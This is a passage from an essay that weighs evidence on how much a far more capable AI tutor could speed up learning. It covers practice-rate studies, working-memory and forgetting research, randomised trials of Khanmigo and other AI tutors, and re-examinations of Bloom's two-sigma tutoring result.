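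speed-up = (E + P) ÷ (E/a + P/b)

where E is the time spent on explanations, P is the time spent on practice, and a and b are how many times faster the better teacher makes each of them. If practice stays the same (b = 1), explanations that are twice as quick to grasp give a speed-up of 1.18, and explanations that are ten times as quick give 1.37. Most of the possible gain comes from the first few improvements.

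The result changes a good deal if better teaching also cuts the practice.

| | Practice stays at 70 hours | Practice falls by a quarter | Practice falls by half | Practice falls by three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations take 30 hours | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.54 | 2.11 |
| Explanations take 15 hours | 1.18 | 1.48 | 2.00 | 3.08 |
| Explanations take 3 hours | 1.37 | 1.80 | 2.63 | 4.88 |
| Explanations take no time | 1.43 | 1.90 | 2.86 | 5.71 |

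Halving the practice would help more than making the explanations perfect. So the argument for a low limit depends on the claim that a better teacher can't greatly reduce the practice a student needs, which is doubtful. A student may spend hours practising a rule she has misunderstood, solving problems that are too easy, or reviewing what she hasn't begun to forget.

Experiments with worked examples, which show a problem being solved step by step, suggest that teaching can cut practice time. Sweller and Cooper (1985) found that algebra students who studied worked examples did better afterwards than students who had spent the lesson solving problems themselves. When Schwonke and colleagues (2009) added worked examples to a geometry program, students needed less time to learn the same skills. The benefit is largest for beginners, though. As students learn more, worked examples stop helping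 and can hinder learning, so the teacher has to bring back ordinary problems for students to solve themselves.

The split between 30 and 70 hours is also invented, and the true proportions vary. A pianist may spend nearly all her time practising, while a reader trying to follow a difficult proof may spend nearly all of it on the explanation. Even a speed-up of 1.43 would be remarkable if it applied to everything, because thirteen years of school would then take about nine. The calculation also assumes that the student finishes the course either way, so it leaves out the gain to someone who would otherwise have given up after 40 hours.

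### How much practice people need

Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, measured how fast people improve with practice. They analysed 1.3 million answers from nearly 7,000 students, who used practice software in mathematics, science and language courses at levels from late primary school to college. They divided each course into small skills, such as knowing to multiply before subtracting in 30 − 2 × 8. Every problem or step that needed a skill counted as one opportunity to practise it, and the software gave feedback on mistakes. They then fitted the equation

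ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = start + rate × n

where p is the chance that a student gets the problem right and n is how many earlier opportunities she has had with that skill. The left side is the log odds, which turns a curve that flattens out near 100% into a straight line. Both the start and the rate can differ between students and between skills.

Most students had already attended a lecture or read about the topic, yet a typical student got only 65% right at the first attempt and needed about seven practice opportunities to reach 80%. Students differed greatly in how much they knew at the start, but very little in how fast they improved.

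| Students ranked by | Opportunities needed at the 25th percentile | Opportunities needed at the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge at the start | 13 | 4 |
| Rate of improvement | 8 | 7 |

*Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, by Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, reports similar results for more than 15,000 students. All three work for Carnegie Learning, which sells teaching software. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, which analyzed 612,000 student interactions with an online chemistry course, similarly found that students' preparation in mathematics made almost no difference to how fast they learned with practice, though students varied widely in what they knew at the start.

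Pessimists can read this as evidence of a natural human speed of learning. Lectures don't get students to mastery, nearly everyone needs the repetitions, and each repetition helps a fast student hardly more than a slow one. But the method may partly explain why the rates look so similar. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, refitted the same model to 26 of the 27 datasets. They point out that students practised the same skill anywhere from a few to several hundred times. Many programs stop setting problems once a student has mastered a skill, so quick students have short records and struggling students have long ones. People usually improve fastest at first, so a straight line through a short record tends to be steeper than one through a long record.

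When Lee and colleagues used only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in students' learning rates rose by a median of 118% in the 20 datasets where they could make the comparison, while the spread in starting knowledge hardly changed. By a rough calculation from their medians, a slower learner needs about 8 practice opportunities and a faster one about 5, compared with 8 and 7 in the original analysis. Starting knowledge still matters more, since on the same assumptions a student who starts out knowing less needs about 9 opportunities and one who knows more needs about 2. So students may well learn at different speeds, which weakens the idea of a single human learning rate but doesn't show that a teacher can change anyone's rate.

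Justin Skycak makes a different criticism, which bears more directly on teaching. In the blog post *Critique of Paper*, he objects that the measured learning rate leaves out whatever students learn from the initial instruction. One student might learn a lot from the lecture and need three problems, while another learns little from it and needs twelve. The equation could give them the same learning rate, with the first student's advantage appearing in a higher starting level.

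A better explanation would probably also raise the score at the first attempt. On these figures, if it raised a weak student from 55% correct to 75%, she would need about 4 opportunities to reach 80% instead of 13. In the example of the 100-hour course, that would cut her practice from 70 hours to about 20, so she would finish in half the time even if she spent as long as before on the explanations. But nobody has shown that an explanation can do this. Koedinger and colleagues suspect that students who start well have mostly had more practice already, for instance by talking about fractions with a parent while making pancakes. An explanation might not be able to replace that practice.

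The learning rates also don't measure the most that teaching could achieve. They come from students using well-designed software with quick feedback. All the students on a given course got essentially the same teaching, so comparing them can show that they are alike but not how they would do with different teaching. Koedinger and colleagues themselves say that people almost certainly learn faster in better conditions. They cite experiments in which researchers worked out more accurately which skills a unit required and redesigned the unit to match, and students learned more.

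They also found that the rate of learning varied about seven times as much between skills as between students. Some skills may be easier to pick up, and others may be slow to learn because the course teaches them badly. If a far more intelligent teacher could split a skill that is slow to learn into two that are quick to learn, the student would need fewer repetitions in total, even though her learning rate hadn't changed.

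### Working memory and chunks

Working memory is a stricter limit, because it applies no matter how motivated the pupil is. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviewed experiments in which people were prevented from repeating items to themselves or grouping them. They could usually hold three to five items in mind, and about four on average. An explanation that requires a beginner to keep seven new ideas in mind at once will therefore fail, however intelligent the teacher is.

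Working memory limits how much a pupil can take in at one time, but not how much she can learn in total. The limit is also measured in chunks, and practice can make a chunk bigger. The number 106618151914 has twelve digits, too many for most people to hold in mind. Someone who knows the dates of the battles of Hastings and Waterloo and the start of the First World War can remember it as three items.

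Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980), in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, studied a student with an ordinary memory who listened to random digits, one per second, and tried to repeat them in order. Over more than 230 hours of practice, the number he could repeat rose from seven to 79. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as running times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. He later learned to arrange these groups into larger ones.

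This is a strong reply to the view that the four-item limit settles the question. But the student's working memory hadn't grown, and when the experimenters gave him letters, he could repeat only about six. He had to build his chunks through long practice, and they helped only with digits. He also invented the method largely by himself, so a good teacher might have saved him many of the 230 hours, but we can't tell how many from one trainee who had no teacher.

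Dresler and colleagues (2017) did teach people a method, and got large gains much sooner. In *Mnemonic Training Reshapes Brain Networks to Support Superior Memory*, volunteers learned to imagine each word on a list at a different spot along a familiar route, and practised for half an hour a day over six weeks. Before the training, people typically recalled 26 to 30 words from a list of 72. Afterwards, those taught the method recalled about 35 more, while a group that had practised a working-memory task gained 11 and an untrained group gained 7. Much of the improvement remained four months later.

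So an ordinary brain can remember far more than it usually does after about 20 hours of training. That counts against the view that pupils are already close to their limit. But orators in ancient Rome used the same method, and a human can teach it from a book, so this finding gives little reason to think people need a superintelligent teacher to improve this much. Remembering a list also isn't the same as understanding a subject. Medical students can use the method to memorise the names of the cranial nerves, but it won't help them work out which one a patient has injured.

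### How much a person can take in and store

Some researchers have tried to measure human limits in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Thomas Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated how fast people add to their long-term memory. He used experiments on reading and recognising pictures, among others. For reading, he compared how well people filled in missing words in a text they had read with how well others did without having read it. His estimates came to one or two bits a second, or about a billion bits by the middle of a person's life.

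In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) estimated how fast people's behaviour expresses information. A very good typist produces about ten characters a second, and each carries only about one bit because English is predictable, so the rate is about 10 bits a second. They found similar rates for tasks as different as playing video games and memorising packs of cards, although the senses take in around a billion bits a second. The digit-span trainee was no faster. A random digit carries 3.3 bits, so at his best he stored 3.3 bits a second, and he kept them only until he repeated them.

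A calculation suggests that these rates, though low, don't severely limit teaching. Suppose someone wants to learn 10,000 foreign words, and the form and meaning of each word together carry 30 bits, for a total of 300,000 bits. At one bit a second, the bottom of Landauer's range, she could store them in 83 hours. Real learners take many times longer, so either something else slows them down or the rate doesn't apply to them. The rate may well not apply, because Landauer's readers were reading their own language and could connect each sentence with things they already knew.

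The rates matter even less for understanding. Choosing between 1,024 possible rules takes only ten bits, which is a second's worth of information by Zheng and Meister's estimate. A scientific theory takes longer to grasp because a pupil has to relate it to other ideas and work out its consequences, not because it contains too many bits. A rate in bits doesn't measure that work. The rates do imply that no teacher could get a person to absorb an encyclopedia in an afternoon, so a far more intelligent teacher would have to gain most of its advantage by choosing what to leave out.

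Forgetting is probably a more important limit, and it sets a minimum calendar time for lasting learning. People remember more when they spread study over several sessions than when they do it all at once, which psychologists call the spacing effect. In *Spacing Effects in Learning*, Cepeda and colleagues (2008) taught more than 1,350 people obscure facts, had them review the facts after a gap of up to three and a half months, and tested them up to a year after the review. For a test a week after the review, the best gap was 20 to 40% of the week, or about one and a half to three days. For a test after a year, it was 5 to 10% of the year, or roughly three to five weeks.

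If a pupil wants to remember something for a year, even a perfect teacher probably shouldn't cram all the teaching into one day. Spacing out the lessons needn't add any hours of study, because she can learn something else in between, and the spacing effect lets her remember more for the same effort. Cepeda and colleagues concluded that many ordinary educational practices are very inefficient. A teacher could gain a lot by timing reviews well. But the program that Lindsey and colleagues tested in a language course already gained something this way without general intelligence, so it isn't clear how much a far more intelligent teacher could add.

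### Whether differences between students leave little for teachers

The psychologist Douglas Detterman (2016) argued in *Education and Intelligence* that students matter far more than teachers. According to the research he reviewed, schools and teachers together account for only about 10% of the differences in school achievement in developed countries (teachers alone account for 1 to 7%), and students' characteristics account for the other 90%. He thought much of the students' share was due to their intelligence.

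He illustrated this with a thought experiment about 50 classes of 20 students. In one version, students go into classes at random and the teachers differ in skill. In the other, the 20 most able students form the first class, the next 20 the second, and so on, and teachers go to classes at random. He expected the teacher's skill to correlate with the class's progress at up to 0.32 in the first version, and the students' ability to correlate with their progress at up to 0.95 in the second. Squaring these correlations gives the same 10% and 90%. These figures are predictions, and nobody has run the experiment.

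Even if the figures are right, they don't limit what new teaching could achieve. Statisticians measure differences by the variance, which is the standard deviation squared, and

teachers' share = variance of teachers' effects ÷ variance of students' scores

The top line depends on how much today's teachers differ from one another, not on how much teaching matters. If every teacher in a country taught arithmetic in Roman numerals, and all of them did it equally well, every difference in scores would come from the pupils and the teachers' share of the variance would be zero. Switching to positional numerals might improve everyone's arithmetic enormously, but the teachers' share would still be zero if they all taught the new method equally well.

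The shares also aren't as small as they look. If teachers account for 1% to 7% of the variance, the standard deviation of their effects is the square root of that, or 0.10 to 0.26 SD. A pupil whose teacher is one standard deviation better than average gains that much, while the median effect of an educational programme in Kraft's collection was 0.10 SD. Detterman's figures do suggest that swapping one current teacher for another won't turn a weak student into a strong one. But they don't show what a teacher unlike any current teacher would do, and optimists can't simply extrapolate from them to a teacher ten standard deviations better.

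Pessimists sometimes cite both Detterman and Koedinger, but the two disagree about why students differ. Detterman attributes the differences largely to intelligence, which he thinks also determines how much students gain from teaching. Koedinger and colleagues think that students learn at similar rates and differ mainly in how many good opportunities to learn they have already had. Lee and colleagues' reanalysis is compatible with both explanations. To the extent that Koedinger is right, part of what Detterman attributes to students results from earlier teaching. If a fifteen-year-old does badly in algebra because somebody taught her fractions poorly at ten, researchers studying this year's teachers will count her weakness as a characteristic of the student.

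## The view that cost and availability matter more than intelligence

People who put availability first think that a competent adult can already teach well by sitting with one pupil and responding to her mistakes, and that the main obstacle is the price. A girl who learned fractions badly at ten might catch up with a few dozen hours of ordinary tutoring, but few schools or families can pay for it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the cost of intensive tutoring in the United States at several thousand dollars per student per year, and schools with the money often struggle to find the staff. A language model can respond to a pupil's mistakes for almost nothing, and Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* presents it as a possible way to teach people individually at scale.

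On this view, AI tutors could transform education even if they taught no better than people do, or somewhat worse, because most pupils would otherwise have no tutor. Making human tutors twice as good would not help those pupils.

### Better hours or more hours

Suppose that a pupil gets 10 hours of tutoring a year and each hour raises her score by 0.008 SD, for a total gain of 0.08 SD. The hourly gain is close to what Oreopoulos and Low estimate for supervised practice on Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises. She would gain 0.16 SD if her tutor taught her twice as much per hour, and 0.40 SD if she instead got five times as many hours with the same quality of tutoring.

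This assumes that the fiftieth hour teaches her as much as the first, and it probably teaches her less. A slightly more general formula allows for that:

gain = q × h^β

where q is the quality of the tutor, h is the number of hours, and β sets how quickly extra hours lose their value. At β = 1 they lose none, and at β = 0.5 she needs four times the hours to double her gain.

| β | Twice the quality, 10 hours | Same quality, 50 hours |
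|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 SD | 0.40 SD |
| 0.7 | 0.16 SD | 0.25 SD |
| 0.5 | 0.16 SD | 0.18 SD |
| 0.3 | 0.16 SD | 0.13 SD |

Multiplying the hours by five helps more than doubling the quality when β is above ln 2 ÷ ln 5, or about 0.43. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear sign that the return per hour changed from one term to the next, but their students averaged at most about 11 hours a year, so this is weak evidence about the return to a fiftieth hour.

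The comparison favors extra hours in other ways. The pupil must take the 40 extra hours from another subject or her free time and spend them working, while better teaching takes no extra time. Doubling is also an arbitrary choice, since nobody knows whether a far more intelligent teacher would raise q tenfold or by a tenth. Quality and hours multiply, so 50 hours with a tutor twice as good would give her 0.80 SD at β = 1, and cheap software might one day supply both the hours and the better teaching.

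The strongest argument for availability is price. A Khan Academy licence that includes an AI tutor costs a school about $15 per student per year. Suppose a human tutor costs $3,000 and raises one pupil's score by 0.3 SD. The same money buys licences for 200 pupils, and if each of them gains 0.07 SD, the total gain is 14 SD, nearly 50 times as much. But the $15 doesn't include the cost of the adults who already supervise the sessions, and buying more licences for a pupil who needs to gain 0.3 SD would not help her.

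### What happened when the tutor was cheap

Khan Academy launched its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 2023. Khanmigo offers hints and guiding questions instead of answers. Oreopoulos and Low tested it for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school they randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Students in those grades who were behind in mathematics used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial sessions. Students in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools already included other practice software.

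The students with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 SD more per school year, and 0.08 SD in the second year, when they practised more. The average over both years is only marginally significant. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers 0.14 SD, the estimate for a student who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year. Students left the sessions when their scores rose, so those assigned to the programme spent only 61% of that year in it. Dividing the second-year gain of 0.084 SD by 0.61 gives 0.14. This estimate assumes that students stop benefiting once they leave, and it is too high if they keep benefiting.

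Whichever figure one uses, the AI seems to have added little. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo found gains of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice on average, and 0.0086 SD in the most efficient classrooms. The Tennessee students gained 0.0072 SD per hour, which is within that range.

They also rarely wrote to the tutor. Although 96% sent it at least one message, the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercises in which they made a mistake. About 39% of the messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and 9% had nothing to do with mathematics, such as requests for a joke. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. One student told the tutor to give the answer, saying there was no point in redoing a problem after getting it wrong.

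So the trial says little about how well Khanmigo teaches a student who uses it. Let u be the share of her practice in which she uses the tutor, and k how many times as much she learns there as she would alone. Then

total learning ÷ learning without the tutor = 1 − u + u × k

The median student used Khanmigo in 14% of exercises. Even if it doubled what she learned in those exercises, her total learning would rise by only 14%. That would add about 0.01 SD to the yearly gain, far too little for the trial to detect. A tutor used this rarely would have to multiply learning in those exercises by about eight to match a tutor that doubled learning in every exercise.

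*Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, reports two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor with elementary-school children in Tennessee. The goal was two 30-minute sessions a week, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026). Although schools set time aside, nearly half of the children who worked alone never used the program. A research brief from Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, summarised in Langreo's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (2026), appears to cite the same finding and gives the share as 40 to 47%. Average use was about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report.

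Researchers knew this pattern long before language models. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes the "five percent problem", a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use educational software as its makers recommend. If a program raises scores by 0.4 SD for those 5% and does nothing for the rest, the average gain is 0.02 SD. Even the 0.4 SD may not come from the program, because students who follow the recommendations tend to be keener and might have improved anyway.

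The same doubt applies to Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor that a school district in Arizona gave to 6,000 middle-school students in 2025–26. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. But nobody assigned students at random to use it more, so their motivation could explain the whole difference. Half the students reached two problems a week, and the program seemed to engage some who are often hard to reach, such as those still learning English. Students could talk aloud to a cartoon of their own teacher, and teachers chose the problems. "It made the students want to use it," said Jing Liu of the University of Maryland, who studied the program. Still, two problems a week is not much practice, and only 6% of the students used Goblins for half an hour a week.

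These results undermine the simplest form of the availability view, which is that schools need only provide a cheap tutor and students will study with it. They are still consistent with the claim that time spent practising matters, since the gains in Tennessee were concentrated in the year when students practised most. A human tutor gets students to spend that time as well as teaching them, because a child can't easily ignore an adult who is sitting beside her and waiting for an answer.

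### When access does harm

A student who does use an AI tutor may use it to avoid thinking. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published an experiment in 2025 with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. The Hechinger Report's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* (2024) describes the design. Teachers reviewed a topic, then each class practised it with ordinary ChatGPT, with a version that gave hints and withheld answers, or with no AI. Afterwards all the students took a test on their own.

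| | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Score on the unaided test, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Version that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

Many of the students with ordinary ChatGPT just asked it for the answer, even though it got only half of the problems right. A more capable model would remove the errors, but that might make copying even more tempting. The teacher considered here wants its pupil to understand, so it wouldn't just hand over solutions, but the pupil may be able to get them from another program in seconds. The students in Turkey also misjudged what they had learned. Those with ordinary ChatGPT didn't think it had harmed their learning, and those with the hint-giving version believed they had done better on the test than they had. A pupil who judges tutors by how much she seems to be learning may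 therefore not choose the one that teaches her most.

A larger trial found that access to an AI tutor lowered grades. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, followed 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. Half of the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their course websites. It ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and drew on materials the instructors selected. Students with access got final grades 0.37 SD lower than students in sections of the same course without it. Across all courses, the grades were 0.29 SD lower, with P below 0.10, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large up to 10% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents hadn't gone to college as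 for other students.

The assistant is unlikely to have done so much damage directly, because few students used it. Playtech's *AI la facultate*, a Romanian news report on the study, says that 14.6% of those with access used it, and that about 40% of these had only one session. It gives the drop across all courses as 2.88 points out of 100. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, they must have lost an average of about 20 points (2.88 ÷ 0.146). Students' recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 SD in the same-course comparison. By a similar calculation, users' participation must have fallen by about 6 SD, which is barely possible.

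The classes may well have differed in other ways. With 15 instructors on each side, chance could have put stricter graders in one group. Instructors with the assistant may also have set fewer online activities, which would fit Playtech's report that students handed in about the same share of their assignments with or without it. The assistant could have had an indirect effect too. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), the university's own account, says that students with access may have gone to office hours less and spent less time with instructors and classmates. But 85% of students ignored the assistant, so it would be odd if it had changed their habits that much.

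The trial is weak evidence that AI tutoring harms learning, and much better evidence that putting an AI tutor on a course website doesn't get students to use it as a tutor. In about 74% of requests, students sought information, explanations or solutions, and in 0.7% they asked for feedback on their own work.

Students with a strong reason to learn may use the same sort of tool well. In Fischer, Rau and Rilke's *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025), 334 university students prepared for an exam with a reward for doing well. One group had only a textbook, another also had an AI tutor after some reading alone, and a third had both throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who had it throughout did better than those who had to wait. According to 190researchblog's *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student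 Learning*, the gains were concentrated among students who knew less at the start and among those less prone to procrastination and distraction.

Unrestricted help hurt students in Turkey but was the best option in this experiment. The difference may be due to the reward, the students' ages, the subject or the newer model. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) describes a Stanford review of 52 experiments and similar studies. The review found that students generally learned more when they used AI for explanations and practice than when they used it to complete their work, but that neither use brought consistent gains.

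### If motivation is a limit that intelligence can't move

People who read these trials pessimistically think that a far more intelligent tutor would have met the same indifference, because a child who never opens the program can't benefit from its explanations. *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, describes a boy who first encountered an AI reading tutor called Amira in a summer reading programme in New Mexico. According to his mother, he looked at her, looked at the screen, and never gave it a chance.

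A change to Khanmigo supports the same conclusion. For most of the trial, students had to click to open the tutor. In January 2026 Khan Academy made it open automatically shortly after the page loaded, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. The students had noticed the tutor but mostly didn't want to discuss their mistakes with it.

Human tutors may get round this partly because they are human. Chris Agnew, who directs the Stanford centre behind the review of 52 studies, told Langreo that relationships are a key part of why students persist and get enough hours. Matthew Kraft, whose collection of trials supplied the benchmarks for effect sizes, said that AI can't guarantee high attendance, sustained tutoring or strong relationships. A boy may do his exercises because he likes his tutor and would be embarrassed to turn up without them. He might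 not feel that embarrassment in front of a machine, in which case making the machine more intelligent wouldn't help.

But the evidence for relationships is less clear than it sounds. In the trials by Robinson and colleagues, some children had a helper who encouraged them and assisted with the technology but didn't teach. The helpers were after-school staff in one district and middle-school students who read well in the other. They got the children to use the program more, but reading scores didn't rise. The extra minutes may have been too few to matter. If they were enough, the program taught too little in them, and a better teacher would have taught more in the same time. Kraft himself added that personalised learning can succeed without a sustained relationship if schools organise it well.

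Learning without a human teacher present can also help. Kelly Miller, who teaches physics at Harvard, said in Harvard Gazette's *What if AI could help students learn, not just do assignments* (2025) that students can ask an AI tutor as many questions as they like without fear of being judged. In her course, students who learned the core material from a purpose-built AI tutor reported feeling more engaged and motivated than those in the usual classroom. A machine may make it easier for students to admit confusion, though it may also make it easier for them to avoid putting in effort.

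Some of what looks like poor motivation may be the fault of adults. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied Khan Academy in Indian schools. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, they argue that such programs often disappoint because schools have to solve technical problems, rearrange timetables and drop other things before anyone knows whether the effort will be worthwhile. A tutor's intelligence doesn't make a classroom available, although a very capable agent might help the school plan its timetable.

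### If motivating people is a skill

Optimists can answer that good teachers succeed partly by getting people to work, and that this depends on knowing the pupil. The boy's sister did try Amira. When she stumbled over the word "usually", the program had her repeat it and spend time defining it. Her mother said the girl knew what the word meant and had only failed to sound it out. A child who has to sit through help she doesn't need will soon want to stop. Her motivation suffered partly because the program had a poor model of what she knew, and a far more intelligent teacher should have a better one.

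Students may also stay silent because they don't know what to ask. Khanmigo mostly waited for them to speak first, and Khan Academy's leaders have said many students struggled to put their questions into words. A human tutor who sees a pupil add the denominators of two fractions doesn't wait for a question. After the trial, Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo so that it joins in during practice without being asked.

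Several experiments suggest that software can change how hard people work, or how much they get from their effort.

- Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, worked with more than 6,000 middle-school students, also in Hamilton County. After a mistake, students without AI could look at a worked solution, which is easy to skim. As The Hechinger Report explains, an AI tutor called Numi took the others through the problem step by step. The best results on a later test came when the tutor was part of the practice routine, though they were only marginally significant and mostly concerned material the students had practised.
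- A team at the University of Pennsylvania gave nearly 800 Taiwanese high-school students the same AI tutor for learning the programming language Python. For half of them, an algorithm kept adjusting the difficulty of the next problem, to avoid both boredom and frustration. That half did better on the final exam, according to The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor*. Better-chosen problems could have kept them interested or simply taught them more, and the exam can't separate the two.
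- Meyer, Page and colleagues, in *Let's Chat*, tested a much simpler chatbot, without generative AI, that sent messages to undergraduates in large courses. Their final grades rose, and they made more use of support such as tutoring.

These results show that the amount of useful work students do isn't fixed. But they are weak evidence that greater intelligence would help, because the improvements came from simple changes that people designed. If a reminder gets a student to see a tutor, schools can send reminders now. Optimists must also claim that after people have made the obvious improvements, a much more intelligent agent could still find ways to make a reluctant pupil care. No trial has tested this, because no AI tutor in these trials was far more intelligent than a human teacher.

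Learning to predict motivation is also harder than learning to predict a pupil's next answer, because it may take months to find out whether a remark made her like mathematics. A teacher with millions of pupils could still learn a good deal from such slow feedback. But it would have to avoid judging its success by time spent at the screen, since jokes, praise and easy problems can keep a child there without teaching her much.

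Much of this evidence concerns children in lessons they didn't choose, and many of them were already behind. An adult who pays for Korean lessons and practises every evening is already committed to learning. Her job may leave her no time for more study, so the quality of each hour matters more for her than it did for the students in Tennessee. How much she could gain depends on how far teaching can still improve.

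## How far the best teaching exceeds ordinary teaching

One way to estimate how far teaching can still improve is to compare the best teaching humans have managed with what most pupils get. If some methods produce several times as much learning in ordinary people, the brain can't be what limits learning in ordinary lessons. A limit set by the learner is more plausible if every serious method produces about the same modest gain, however much work went into it. Even a large gap between the best and ordinary teaching wouldn't show how much the best could still improve.

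### Where the two standard deviations came from

The famous 2 SD gain from tutoring comes from *The 2 Sigma Problem* (Bloom, 1984). Two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, randomly assigned pupils in grades four, five and eight to three kinds of teaching. Some learned in an ordinary class of about 30. Others learned in a class of the same size by mastery learning, in which pupils take a quiz, get help with whatever they missed and take a second quiz. The rest had a tutor, either to themselves or shared with one or two other pupils. Each group had 11 lessons over three weeks.

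At the end, the average tutored pupil scored 2 SD above the average of the ordinary class, and the average pupil in mastery learning about 1 SD above it. About 90% of the tutored pupils reached a level that only the top 20% of the ordinary class did. Aptitude also mattered less with a tutor, where its correlation with the final score was 0.25, compared with 0.60 in ordinary classes. This counts somewhat against Detterman's view that intelligence largely determines how much pupils gain from teaching. Bloom attributed the low correlation to the narrow range of the tutored pupils' scores. The range could have been narrow because good teaching had brought nearly everyone to a high level, or because the test was too easy to tell the pupils apart.

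Von Hippel (2024), in *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, re-examined the two dissertations and found the experiments small but well designed. He accepts the 2 SD effect but notes that the tutored pupils got much more than a tutor. They took the same kind of quizzes as the mastery-learning group, and anyone who scored below 80% (in Anania's study) or 90% (in Burke's) got corrections and a second quiz. In Anania's data, the tutored pupils' scores rose between the first and second quizzes by 11 percentage points in week one, 20 in week two and 30 in week three, although Bloom wrote that they needed very little of this corrective work. Mastery learning, which had the quizzes and corrections but no tutor, produced about 1.1 SD, which leaves about 0.9 SD for the tutor.

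The tutors also received training and coaching that the classroom teachers didn't, so part of the 0.9 SD may come from better technique rather than individual attention. That hardly weakens the evidence here, since a more intelligent teacher should also have better technique.

The extra study time matters more. According to Burke, the corrections and second quizzes took about an extra hour a week. Bloom reports that tutored pupils were on task for over 90% of class time, compared with 65% for pupils in the ordinary class. If each lesson lasted 50 minutes, the tutored pupils worked for about 11 hours and the others for about 6. Getting pupils to work is part of teaching, but the tutored pupils may not have learned much more per hour of work.

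Bloom said he had adapted his table of effects from a review by Herbert Walberg, which put the effect of tutoring at only 0.40 SD. Von Hippel noticed that Bloom kept that number but relabelled it as the effect of remedial tutoring by other pupils, and put the 2 SD his own students had found at the top of the table.

### What tutoring usually achieves

Other research on tutoring fits both the 0.9 SD and the 0.40 SD figures reasonably well, after allowing for differences between the tests. Von Hippel cites a 1982 meta-analysis by Cohen, Kulik and Kulik, in which tutoring raised scores by 0.84 SD on narrow tests that the researchers wrote and by 0.27 SD on standardised tests. Only one of its 65 studies, with 32 students, found an effect of 2 SD. In 2020 Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan reviewed 96 randomised studies of tutoring and found an average effect of 0.37 SD, with no study reaching 2 SD.

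These averages may be higher than school systems can achieve. In *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024) pooled 265 randomised trials. In large American programmes assessed with standardised tests, the effects were a third to a half as large as in the full collection, mainly because effects fell steeply as programmes grew.

Some of this may be due to the number of hours pupils are taught. Von Hippel describes a study of four large school districts that paid private companies to tutor disadvantaged pupils. The pupils got about half an hour a week on average, mostly in groups, and scores rose only in Chicago, by 0.06 SD. Some Chicago high schools later hired Saga Education, which trained its tutors for 100 hours and gave pairs of students 45 minutes of tutoring every school day. Mathematics scores rose by 0.16 to 0.37 SD, about three to six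 times the earlier gain in Chicago. But Saga's students also got more than seven times as many hours a week, so the comparison doesn't show that better-organised tutoring taught them more per hour.

Kurt VanLehn's comparison of human tutors with tutoring software gives pessimists better support. As VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, explained, researchers had expected students to learn more when a tutor could respond to smaller pieces of their work. The simplest software checks only the final answer. Step-based software checks each line of working, and a human can respond to a half-finished thought. VanLehn reviewed experiments that compared tutoring with "no tutoring", which Marginal Revolution's *How good are computers as tutors?* (2013) quotes him as defining as instruction in the same content without a tutor. The University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent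 Tutoring Systems* gives his results:

| Kind of tutor | Gain over no tutoring |
|---|---|
| Software that checks answers | 0.31 SD |
| Software that checks each step | 0.76 SD |
| Human | 0.79 SD |

VanLehn called this an interaction plateau. More fine-grained feedback helps until the tutor responds to every step, and beyond that it hardly helps. The human tutors' greater intelligence seems to have added almost nothing. They could understand speech, read faces and reason about the subject, while the software followed rules programmers wrote, yet students learned about the same amount from both.

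But a tutor's intelligence helps only if the tutor uses it to teach. The tutors whom Jeong and colleagues studied missed nearly all of their students' false beliefs. If most human tutors correct wrong steps without working out why students took them, software that does the same should do as well as those tutors. So the plateau may show how much students gain from having their steps corrected, and a teacher that understood why students made their mistakes might exceed it.

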